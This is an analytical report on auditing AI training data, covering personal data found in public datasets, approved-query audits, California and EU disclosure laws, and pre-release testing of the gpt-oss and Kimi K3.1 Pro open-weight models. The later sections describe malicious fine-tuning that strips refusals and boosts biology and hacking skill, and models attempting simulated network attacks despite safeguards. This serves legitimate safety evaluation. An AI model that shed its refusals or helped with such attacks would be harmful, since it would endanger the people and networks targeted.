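To protect the people in the pictures, CommonPool's makers ran a face detector called SCRFD over the images and published the position of each face it found, so that the download program could blur the faces. To check this, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition found at least one face and SCRFD found none. The auditors looked at all 1,445 and sorted them.

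| What the image showed | Number |
|---|---|
| A real human face | 854 |
| A drawing or cartoon | 357 |
| No face | 234 |

A rate of 854 in 100,000 implies about 109 million images with unblurred faces in the full dataset, and the auditors gave a range of 100 to 119 million. They called this estimate a lower bound because Rekognition misses faces too. Most of the faces were smaller than 20 by 20 pixels and hard to recognise, but 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13.

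Even a perfect face detector would have left personal information exposed. Users can turn off the blurring and use the published face positions to find and crop each face. Blurring a face also doesn't hide the number on a passport or the person's name in a caption. The dataset's makers had filtered it for sexual and toxic content but had not removed identity numbers or email addresses.

Adding such a filter would be of limited help. Fewer than a quarter of the images returned by the résumé search were usable résumés, and the search still missed others. A stricter filter would catch more passports but also delete more harmless pictures. With 12.8 billion pairs, an error rate of one in a thousand affects millions of images.

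### What auditors and thieves got from the same files

Critics of open data are right here that auditors and thieves can read the same files, and both can also use the same software. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists TruffleHog among the tools that intruders have used to collect credentials from victims' computers. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that in 2026 an outsider used a leaked credential to download samples of what people had typed into AI models hosted by Together AI, then tested the secrets found in them. Truffle Security's staff also start by testing each key, but they stop after checking what it gives access to, whereas a thief goes on to use that access.

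If the median credential in The Stack v3 had been public for more than two years, attackers also had more than two years to find it before the auditors did. It is unknown whether any did, because testing whether a key still works does not show who else has tried it.

But most of these leaks began outside the datasets. Truffle Security found that most of the Hugging Face datasets containing AWS keys were copies of public code, which thieves could already search on GitHub. The pictures in CommonPool were also on the open web. Of the 168 résumés, 54 came from a domain of Microsoft's search engine Bing, so an ordinary image search might have found some of them. In such cases the dataset makes searching easier and adds copies that remain after the owner deletes the original.

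In at least one case, publishing a dataset exposed a live AWS key. An employee or contractor working with a Brazilian lending company's code apparently pasted it into a chatbot with the key inside. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and other users then copied it about 18 times. Before the dataset's release, a thief could not have found the key by searching the web.

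Both kinds of leak are poor reasons to let outsiders discover the problem after release. Code is widely known to contain keys, and the scanner that finds them is free, so dataset makers can run it before publication. LAION could likewise have compared its images with lists of known abuse images before release. Outside auditors are more useful for finding what no standard scanner looks for, such as the hospital photograph.

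A company that trains privately on public code may have the same keys in its data, and its model can memorise and repeat them, but outsiders cannot count them. Truffle Security could alert Hugging Face and the issuers of the keys only because the datasets were public. Its scan gave defenders a warning, though many ignored it.

### Exposures that somebody can end

A leaked key is close to the ideal case under Shevlane and Dafoe's test of whether an effective remedy can spread quickly. Once the owner or the service revokes the key, every copy in every dataset becomes useless at once, including copies nobody knows about. Most of the personal records in CommonPool have no such remedy.

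| What the file exposes | What somebody can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A key to a cloud account | Revoke the key | Anything a thief has already taken |
| A credit card | Cancel the card | The holder's name |
| A passport | Cancel and replace it | Name, date of birth and photograph |
| A résumé | Change the phone number or email address | Work history and relatives' details |
| A named child in hospital | Delete the original photograph | Every downloaded copy |

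The leaked key in the first row gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data on some 300 million people. The owner could revoke the key, but if a thief copied the data first, nobody could undo the exposure. How quickly a key is revoked therefore matters more than whether it can be revoked.

For the lower rows, the usual remedy is to have the picture taken down. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their subset in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, although all had worked two years earlier. About a fifth of those failures happened because the website refused permission. Some people and websites had evidently withdrawn their pictures, but the captions were still in the published table. As with LAION's datasets, earlier downloads also still contained the images. By then, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool and smaller versions, 2.2 million times.

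Copies also spread before anyone builds a dataset. In one case, the auditors traced a picture of a military document showing a social security number to a social media account under the same name. The copy in CommonPool came from a different website, so deleting the original post would not have removed the picture from the dataset.

European privacy law covers personal data even when it is already public, and gives people a right to demand its erasure. But to use that right fully, a person would have to know that the dataset included them and write to every developer who had downloaded it. When somebody found a picture from their own medical records in LAION-5B, one of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the picture was responsible. An audit after publication can warn the next dataset maker about records like these, but it does very little for the person in the picture.

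### Searching a dataset without seeing it

Outsiders might be able to search training data without anybody publishing it. EleutherAI tried this with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying private data. EleutherAI played the part of an AI developer and kept a dataset on its own computers. An outside evaluator searched it through PySyft, OpenMined's software, in six steps:

1. The evaluator received mock data, with the same structure as the real dataset but invented contents.
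2. Using the mock data as a guide, the evaluator wrote a program to answer a question about the real data.
3. The evaluator tested the program on the mock data.
4. The evaluator submitted the program to EleutherAI.
5. EleutherAI read the program and could ask for changes or approve it.
6. The approved program ran on the real data, and EleutherAI checked the results before releasing them.

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes an evaluation of whether a language model trained on a particular dataset would have had access to knowledge about certain biological agents. The partners chose fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza viruses and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The dataset had more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK AI Safety Institute had supplied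 a private collection with a lot of sensitive material about these agents.

The evaluator's program scored documents by a standard method called TF-IDF. It multiplies how often a word appears in a document by a measure of how rare the word is across the dataset:

score = (share of the document's words that are the search term) × log(all documents ÷ documents containing the term)

A word that appears in every document scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. If "subtilis" appeared in 20 of 200,000 documents, the second factor would be log(10,000), or 4 in base 10, and a document that used the word often would rise to the top.

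The search flagged about 60 documents. The evaluator received only a summary of the results. Because the partners knew which documents were about the agents, they could calculate precision (the share of flagged documents that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that the search flagged).

| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
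| influenza | 21% | 57% |

For RSV, almost nine in ten flagged documents were false alarms, and the search missed four in ten of the relevant ones. OpenMined and EleutherAI attributed these errors to the crude search method and thought a search based on meaning would do better. They aimed to show that the procedure works, and it did, because an outsider learned that the dataset contained the material without reading any of it.

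The partners could measure the errors in the table only because they knew the right answers. An auditor of a real company's data would see that 60 documents matched but could not tell that most were irrelevant unless the company agreed to release some of them. Better software would not remove this weakness. EleutherAI and OpenMined therefore advised evaluators to first measure how well their method works on other data.

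### What each side wants to hide

In this procedure, the developer reads the auditor's program before it runs. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that auditors also have secrets worth protecting, and that most work on outside access has addressed only the developer's secrets.

They state the problem with sets. Call the model's owner M and the evaluator E. Each has some information it wants to keep private, P, and some information it requires from the other, R. A privacy problem exists when these overlap, for example when the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide. A mutual privacy problem exists when the overlap runs in both directions:

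P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅

Owners often want to hide training data that auditors need to know about. Some of their reasons are respectable, such as the cost of collecting the data and the privacy of the people in it. A less respectable reason is that secrecy makes it harder for copyright holders to sue. Auditors need to know what a model was trained on to interpret its performance. The paper gives the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams, which looks less impressive to somebody who knows that programmers have posted code for many similar animals online.

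The second overlap covers the auditor's test questions and methods. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in the next model's training data and inflate its score. A developer that knows the method can train the model to satisfy it. Some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, are also dangerous to leak.

The EleutherAI project protected the owner well and the evaluator hardly at all, though this did no harm in a friendly demonstration. But if an auditor suspects that a company trained on stolen medical records and submits a program that searches for a particular hospital's name, the company learns what the auditor suspects. It can then refuse, ask for weeks of changes, or delete the records before approving the search. Bucknall and colleagues discuss cryptography and special hardware that might protect both sides, for example by hiding a program's code from the owner while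 it runs. Such a system would also have to stop a hidden program from copying out the data, which is what reviewing programs is meant to prevent.

### How free an audit by approved query can be

An auditor who uses PySyft can ask any question that a Python program can answer, which allows much more freedom than choosing from a developer's list of tests. Several of the audits of public datasets could have worked this way. Counting the captions that pair "Desi" with sexual terms takes a few lines of code and returns two numbers. Matching images against lists of known abuse images also returns a count, and Thiel's team did not want to see the images.

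The CommonPool audit would have lost much more if it had been limited to approved queries. The auditors looked at the suspected résumés, found that most were unusable, and then searched the web for the people named. An approved query would have returned a count of 3,634, more than 20 times the number they could confirm. Bucknall and colleagues similarly point out that being able to ask only whether a dataset contains a given item can help to find copyright violations, but is probably too little for an auditor who wants to explore the data for harmful content.

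So auditors can still test a suspicion, but they mostly can't read around until something looks wrong, which is how people find harms that nobody told them to look for. A developer could restore some of this freedom by letting auditors read a random sample in a secure room. That would help with common problems but not with rare ones, as the search for abuse images in LAION-5B showed.

The owner's veto is a separate problem and easier to reduce. An independent body could approve the queries, or the developer could be required to publish each refusal with its reasons. Reviewing only the results, instead of the auditor's program, would keep the auditor's suspicions private for longer, but a reviewer can usually infer from the results what the auditor was looking for.

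For personal records, approved queries still seem better than publication. They let an auditor learn that a dataset contains passports without giving the passports to anyone else. But they also keep auditors from exploring the data freely, which is harder to justify for ordinary web text with little private information.

### Whether the data shown is the data used

An auditor who cannot see a dataset also has to trust that it is the right one. A dishonest developer could remove embarrassing documents first, or run the query on a different dataset. EleutherAI and OpenMined listed this as unfinished work, since evaluators need strong assurance that their program ran as written on the data the developer promised.

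If the developer published a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole dataset before training, an auditor could in principle detect any later change. The auditor would still need a trusted party or tamper-resistant hardware to confirm that the query ran on the data with that fingerprint. The fingerprint also would not prove that the developer had trained the model on that dataset and nothing else.

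Outsiders can use the model to partly check whether the dataset is complete, because models sometimes reproduce their training data, as DeepMind's chatbot did. If the model reproduces a distinctive passage that a query cannot find in the dataset, the developer has probably left something out. Finding no such passage is only weak evidence that the dataset is complete, because a model reproduces only a small part of its training data.

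Publication does not fully settle the question either. When Hong and colleagues tried to fetch their images in 2025, more than a fifth were no longer available, so they examined a different collection from the one a developer would have downloaded in 2023. With a fully open model such as Olmo, outsiders can at least retrain a small version on the published data and compare it with the original. Outsiders who may only query a dataset can't do this unless the developer also lets them train on it.

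## California and the European Union: laws that require a summary of training data

Ai2 publishes the training data for its Olmo models, but most developers neither publish theirs nor let outsiders run approved searches on it. Two laws now require developers to describe their training data, though neither requires them to release it. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has required a public summary for new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 regulators have been able to fine companies that don't provide one.

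### Twelve items for California

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use. That includes individuals and government agencies as well as companies, and free systems as well as paid ones. It covers systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post the documentation on their own websites before Californians can use a system, and again before any update that materially changes its functions or performance. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, with 12 items:

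1. their sources or owners
2. how they serve the system's purpose
3. how many data points they contain, which may be a range
4. what types of data points these are
5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
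9. whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
10. when the developer collected them
11. when the developer first used them
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which a computer generates

Developers can answer several of these items with yes or no. Nearly any large collection of web pages contains personal information, so an auditor learns very little from a "yes" to item 7. CommonPool's makers had given a similar warning, but finding the passports required searching the images.

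The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and military or national security systems available only to a federal body. It has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models, and it sets no penalty. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that a legislative committee saw the state's Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcement. California's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to do this.

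### What the European template requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including free and open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which was published nine days before the duty began. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

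The Commission meant the summaries mainly to help copyright holders and people whose personal data a company may have used. But it also wanted to help researchers assess risks and harms associated with the data, so it is fair to judge the summaries by what an auditor needs.

| Type of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
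| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which kinds of material |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites it crawled (collected automatically) | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and a list of the main domain names |
| Users' data | Whether it used any, and from which products |
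| Synthetic data | The AI models that generated it, by name if they are on the market |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the provider's public data of the same kind, such as text or images. Providers must list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that had crawled 5 million domains would have to name 500,000 of them, so the list could be the most informative part of the summary.

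Other parts are vague to protect trade secrets. Providers report the amount of text in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. WebText's 40 gigabytes would come to roughly 10 billion tokens. Olmo 3's main dataset is about 600 times as large, but both would fall in the middle range. Providers don't have to list individual works or reveal how much data came from each source, and they describe only in general terms how they removed illegal content. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that they tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular website.

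A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office can also demand documents, obtain access to a model and order corrections, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The office checks whether a provider has filled in the form properly, but not whether particular works were in the data.

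### Most large companies waited until fines were possible

During the first year, when the AI Office could not yet impose fines, the largest developers published almost nothing in the required form. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI and Google released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in 2025 with only very brief descriptions of the training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found four labelled summaries in January 2026, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI had told journalists that they were still working out what the law required.

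OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July, four days before enforcement began. On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab includes two of the researchers who had made the January search. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The number missing is uncertain because versions of one model sometimes share a summary. Still, the timing suggests that the prospect of fines persuaded companies to publish something.

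The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The lab noted that the AI Office was also investigating the summaries of training data.

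### OpenAI's summary, line by line

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model went on the EU market.

| Subject | OpenAI's entry | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | The amount from each source |
| Large public datasets | Text from Common Crawl | The version of Common Crawl, the filters, and the names of any large image, audio and video datasets |
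| Crawled websites | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals" | The domain names |
| Private datasets | Data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | The subject matter and the suppliers |
| Users' data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs | How much, and which personal details remained after filtering |
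| Synthetic data | Output from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models | How much, and which other companies' models |
| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" fingerprint matching and classifiers | Which measures OpenAI used, and what they found |

Some of these gaps exist because the template does not require amounts for each source. Others exist because OpenAI gave categories instead of the list of domain names that the template requires. The AI Accountability Lab found in August that no provider had named the websites it crawled. In 2019, however, OpenAI published a list of the 1,000 most common websites in WebText, though no law required it.

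The entry on public datasets also looks incomplete. OpenAI stated that it had used public datasets of text, images, video and audio, but it named only Common Crawl, for text. If no dataset made up more than 3% of the public image data, OpenAI must have used at least 34 image datasets, because 33 at 3% each make up only 99%. The same applies to video and audio. This is possible, but a regulator could reasonably ask OpenAI to confirm it.

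The dates are also hard to interpret. OpenAI gave the period of its crawled data as about March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in 2015. In its separate California disclosure, which covers its systems together, it said data collection began around 2018, according to Popular AI. The 2013 date may refer to when somebody first saved the pages, not when OpenAI obtained them. Because OpenAI published these dates, an auditor can at least spot the discrepancy and ask about it.

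### High grades and useful information

Some developers gave fuller answers. Blankvoort and colleagues scored five documents on up to 242 points, weighting the more important points more heavily. They rated the Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models highest, at 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The summary followed the template closely, and every field was either filled in or marked as not applicable.

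Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by writing that it followed the relevant laws on personal information. The document left out the part on users' data. However, Microsoft had not labelled the document as its AI Act summary, so it may not have been trying to complete the form.

A summary can get a high grade and still give an auditor little to work with. Bria AI scored 87% and 95% for the summary of its Bria 3.2 model, partly because it used only licensed data, about which the template requires very little. Licensing helps protect the owners of the material, but an auditor can't learn from it what the data contains or whether it is biased against some groups.

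The scores also depend on judgement. One researcher graded each document and another checked the result, so readers cannot tell how closely two independent graders would have agreed. The widest gaps between scores are still convincing because they come largely from missing answers. In the lab's December table, small open developers such as France's Pleias had the best grades. GPT-6 Astra had a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the Phi-4 document was last.

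### Which audit questions a summary could settle

Even a perfectly completed template would let outsiders answer only some of the questions that auditors have asked about public datasets.

| Question from an earlier audit | What a complete EU summary would show |
|---|---|
| Did the model learn from a dataset with known faults, such as LAION-5B? | Yes or no, if the dataset was large enough for the provider to have to name it |
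| How much text came from unreliable news sites? | The names of the main sites crawled, but not the amounts |
| Whose writing did a filter remove? | Nothing specific |
| Do captions pair words such as "Desi" with pornography? | Nothing |
| Do any links lead to child abuse images? | Only the general precautions |
| Does the data contain test questions, passports or working passwords? | Nothing specific |

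The first row matters because once a company names a dataset, outsiders can apply every existing audit of that dataset to the company's model. This is how Thiel's findings about LAION-5B came to apply to Stable Diffusion.

But a dataset's name is not enough to identify the training data if the company used only part of the dataset. Common Crawl publishes new versions regularly, and the AI Accountability Lab found that most providers did not specify which ones they used. Developers also filter the data they take from Common Crawl, as Google did to make C4. Under the EU template, a provider can describe how it chose the data in general terms, without measuring whose writing it filtered out.

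Websites in Common Crawl don't have to appear in the list of domains, because that list covers only pages collected by the provider or somebody working for it. To examine those sites, an auditor needs the exact version of Common Crawl that the provider used.

Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* (2023) argued that a single document can describe only a limited amount of a dataset of billions of texts, and recommended search tools as well. One such tool lets people search ROOTS, the dataset used to train the BLOOM language model, and shows short extracts with potentially sensitive details removed. An auditor could use it to look for a particular harm without the developer releasing all the data.

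### xAI's challenge to the California law

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On 16 January xAI asked the court to suspend enforcement against it during the case, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

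xAI argued that its choice of datasets was valuable because competitors did not know it. Forcing the company to reveal trade secrets without compensation would therefore be an unconstitutional taking of property. xAI also argued that the law was too vague and that the state was forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.

The free speech claim depends largely on how strictly a court examines the law. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law was closely tailored to a compelling interest. California replied that the summaries were factual information about a product, which it called "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Courts apply a less demanding test to rules about commercial speech.

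On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. Bernal considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

xAI had also pointed to the exemptions for security and defence as evidence that the law discriminates by content. LawAI, a legal research group, found this argument weak. It was similarly doubtful about xAI's suggestion that the law involves politically controversial claims about bias, since developers do not have to report on bias at all. California did, however, tell the appeal court that the summaries could help people judge where a system's biases come from, which gives xAI's suggestion slightly more support.

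The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision as of 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now. Bernal has paused the main case, and developers still have to publish summaries of their training data.

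California says that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to reveal. xAI replies that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. California's argument seems stronger so far, because xAI's disclosure names only broad categories such as public internet data and third-party material. xAI's argument would be stronger if the state demanded the names of specific datasets. Those names are closer to what auditors need, so the summaries that are easiest for California to defend may be the least useful to auditors.

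### Books3 and the legal cost of openness

Competition aside, companies also have reason to be vague because specific disclosures can show authors that their books were used. The Pile, a dataset EleutherAI published in 2020, included Books3, the text of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate library. EleutherAI documented the Pile's main components separately, and anyone could download Books3 and search it, so authors could find out that their books were in it. They could also connect those books to Meta, because Meta listed Books3 as a source in its report on its first Llama model.

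Authors then raised Meta's use of Books3 in a copyright lawsuit. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, it described the training data in one paragraph and added a page on safety and bias, according to Hugging Face. The order of events suggests that the lawsuit made Meta more secretive, but it cannot be the only reason for the wider trend, because Google and OpenAI had also been disclosing less. Google published the means to rebuild its C4 dataset in 2019, but only one sentence about the data for its PaLM 2 model in 2023.

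Meta later won a ruling that it was fair to train AI on authors' copyrighted work without their consent. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reported that the 13 authors in the case asked for permission to appeal. Even a company that wins in court may regret having named its sources if the disclosure leads to years of litigation, as it did here.

Secrecy makes such lawsuits harder to bring, but not impossible. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, although Anthropic had not published a list of the websites it used for training. A large website may be able to recognise a company's crawler in its own records, but a novelist whose book a company copied from a pirate library has no such evidence and depends much more on disclosure.

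Mandatory summaries could remove the disadvantage of being honest about training data, but only if regulators insist that every competitor name its sources. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries it had read.

Another response is to train on data that a developer can publish with less legal risk. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including research papers, code, books and government documents. They used it to train two language models with 7 billion weights each, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size.

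That is good evidence that developers can build a useful small model without pirated books, but not that they could train the most advanced models this way. Eight terabytes is roughly 2 trillion tokens, while OpenAI used more than 10 trillion for GPT-6 Astra. Openly licensed text can also contain toxic passages, leaked passwords or personal details. Auditors would still have to look for those, but the developer could let them do so without giving copyright holders an obvious reason to sue.

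### Will Orr's objection to lists of contents

Better lists might still leave out what matters most: why developers chose a dataset and how anyone could contest the choice. Orr (2026) argued in October, in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, that knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about either. Developers make many improvised decisions as they build a dataset, then document the process as a tidy sequence of steps, so readers may never learn that the developers had other options.

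Orr gives the example of web crawlers, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run. Outsiders do not know how these crawlers find new pages or prioritise them. Earlier research found that these methods can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional websites. A list of domains might show the imbalance but not the rule that caused it, and critics would need to know the rule to argue for a different one.

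The audits of C4 and LAION-400M support Orr's point. In both cases the filter was part of the problem, so auditors needed to know how the developer had selected the data as well as what remained.

But knowing why a developer chose its data is much less useful than seeing the data itself. OpenAI explained how it chose WebText's pages, but Gehman and colleagues had to examine the text to learn how much of it came from banned or restricted Reddit communities. LAION explained its methods in detail but did not know how many abuse images its links led to.

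Orr claims only that a dataset's contents are insufficient, not that they are useless. Most auditors currently lack the contents too. Orr notes that in the Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, companies were particularly opaque about how they had acquired their training data and about its characteristics. The EU template could meet part of both demands with one more field, in which providers would state the purpose of each major filter and measure what it removed, as the auditors of C4 did for dialects of English.

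## gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2025 to 2026: releasing model weights after testing for dangerous skills

Summaries of training data don't show what a model can do, so some developers test for that themselves. The norm of publishing harmful findings is hardest to defend when they show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss for such skills, published the results and released the weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026. Between the two releases, Anthropic published a long report on Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public.

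### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Developers had usually judged the safety of an open-weight model by how often it refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they further trained the larger of its two versions, with about 120 billion weights, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They called this malicious fine-tuning.

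They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model still answered general science questions about as well as before. Then they trained it in each field. For biology, they trained it on public and in-house question sets and taught it to use a web browser better. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

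OpenAI's researchers compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They also compared it with OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large on several tests | Slight, within the margin of error |
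| Compared with o3 | Worse on three of four in-house tests, one point better on the fourth | No better on any test |
| Compared with other open-weight models | Usually the best, often by little | Not compared |

On one of the biology tests, the version OpenAI meant to release scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above 20%, OpenAI's estimate for human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after being trained on that skill.

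Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon. More training in hacking did little to fix these weaknesses.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field. OpenAI released the weights but not the maliciously trained versions, and described the training only in outline.

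### How much the comparison supports the release

Some of the study's shortcuts made gpt-oss look more dangerous, compared with other open-weight models, than it was. Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, so the other models could probably have done better with it. If one of them matched gpt-oss without that training, releasing gpt-oss gave attackers little they could not already get.

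Other shortcuts in the testing could have made the models look less dangerous than they were. The training sets were small and the tools simple. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data, and Wallace and colleagues did not test what would happen if an attacker put it back, which they listed among the study's limits.

The margin in biology was also small. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests, in which the maliciously trained model did about as well as o3 on average. The maliciously trained model scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with web access. OpenAI had judged o3 below the High threshold, but in July 2025 it had treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. So gpt-oss performed about as well as a model not far below the threshold, and some of the tests had margins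 of error of several points.

An open-weight model that matches o3 can still be less safe, because OpenAI can monitor how people use o3 and close suspicious accounts. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate what an attacker could get from o3 by tricking it. This estimate is fair for an attacker who succeeds, but it leaves out the chance of getting caught.

They also warned against judging each release only by what it adds to the models already available. A series of small increases could add up to a large one, as with GPT-2's staged release.

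### Kimi K3.1 Pro: hacking material removed late in training

A year later, open-weight models had become much better at hacking. In July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Government evaluators tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, Forkast reported. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

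Moonshot AI made K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, by training K3 much further, as its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains. According to Maier's (2026) summary of that post in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during this extra training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the tasks the model practised on. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

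Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the model with a version trained without the removal. Each model had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, security material left in | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
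| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model failed twice as often as the unfiltered one but still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

One likely reason for the small effect is that Moonshot started from K3, which had already learned about security from its own training data. Another is that writing software and breaking into it require many of the same skills. The gpt-oss study fits this second explanation. If general weaknesses held that model back, then a model that gets better at long programming tasks will also get better at hacking, even if nobody trains it to hack.

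### What Moonshot's disclosure achieved

Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next day. The company had announced the test results 12 days earlier, which gave people who defend computer networks only a little warning.

Other developers probably learned more from Moonshot's comparison of the same model with and without the safety measure. Few companies have published such a comparison, and this one suggests that removing security material late in training is not enough. A developer who had read only that Moonshot "removed cyberattack data" might have expected far more protection than the removal gave.

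Moonshot also said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a rule that outsiders can hold it to. According to Maier, the company considered K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

K3.1 Pro scored 64% on an index of hacking skill run by the firm Artificial Analysis, against 57% for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. DeepSeek's model had scored higher on Moonshot's own test, but the two tests measure different tasks and may have used different versions of DeepSeek's model. If the outside index is the better guide, K3.1 Pro did give attackers a more skilled hacking model than they could already download, even after the removal.

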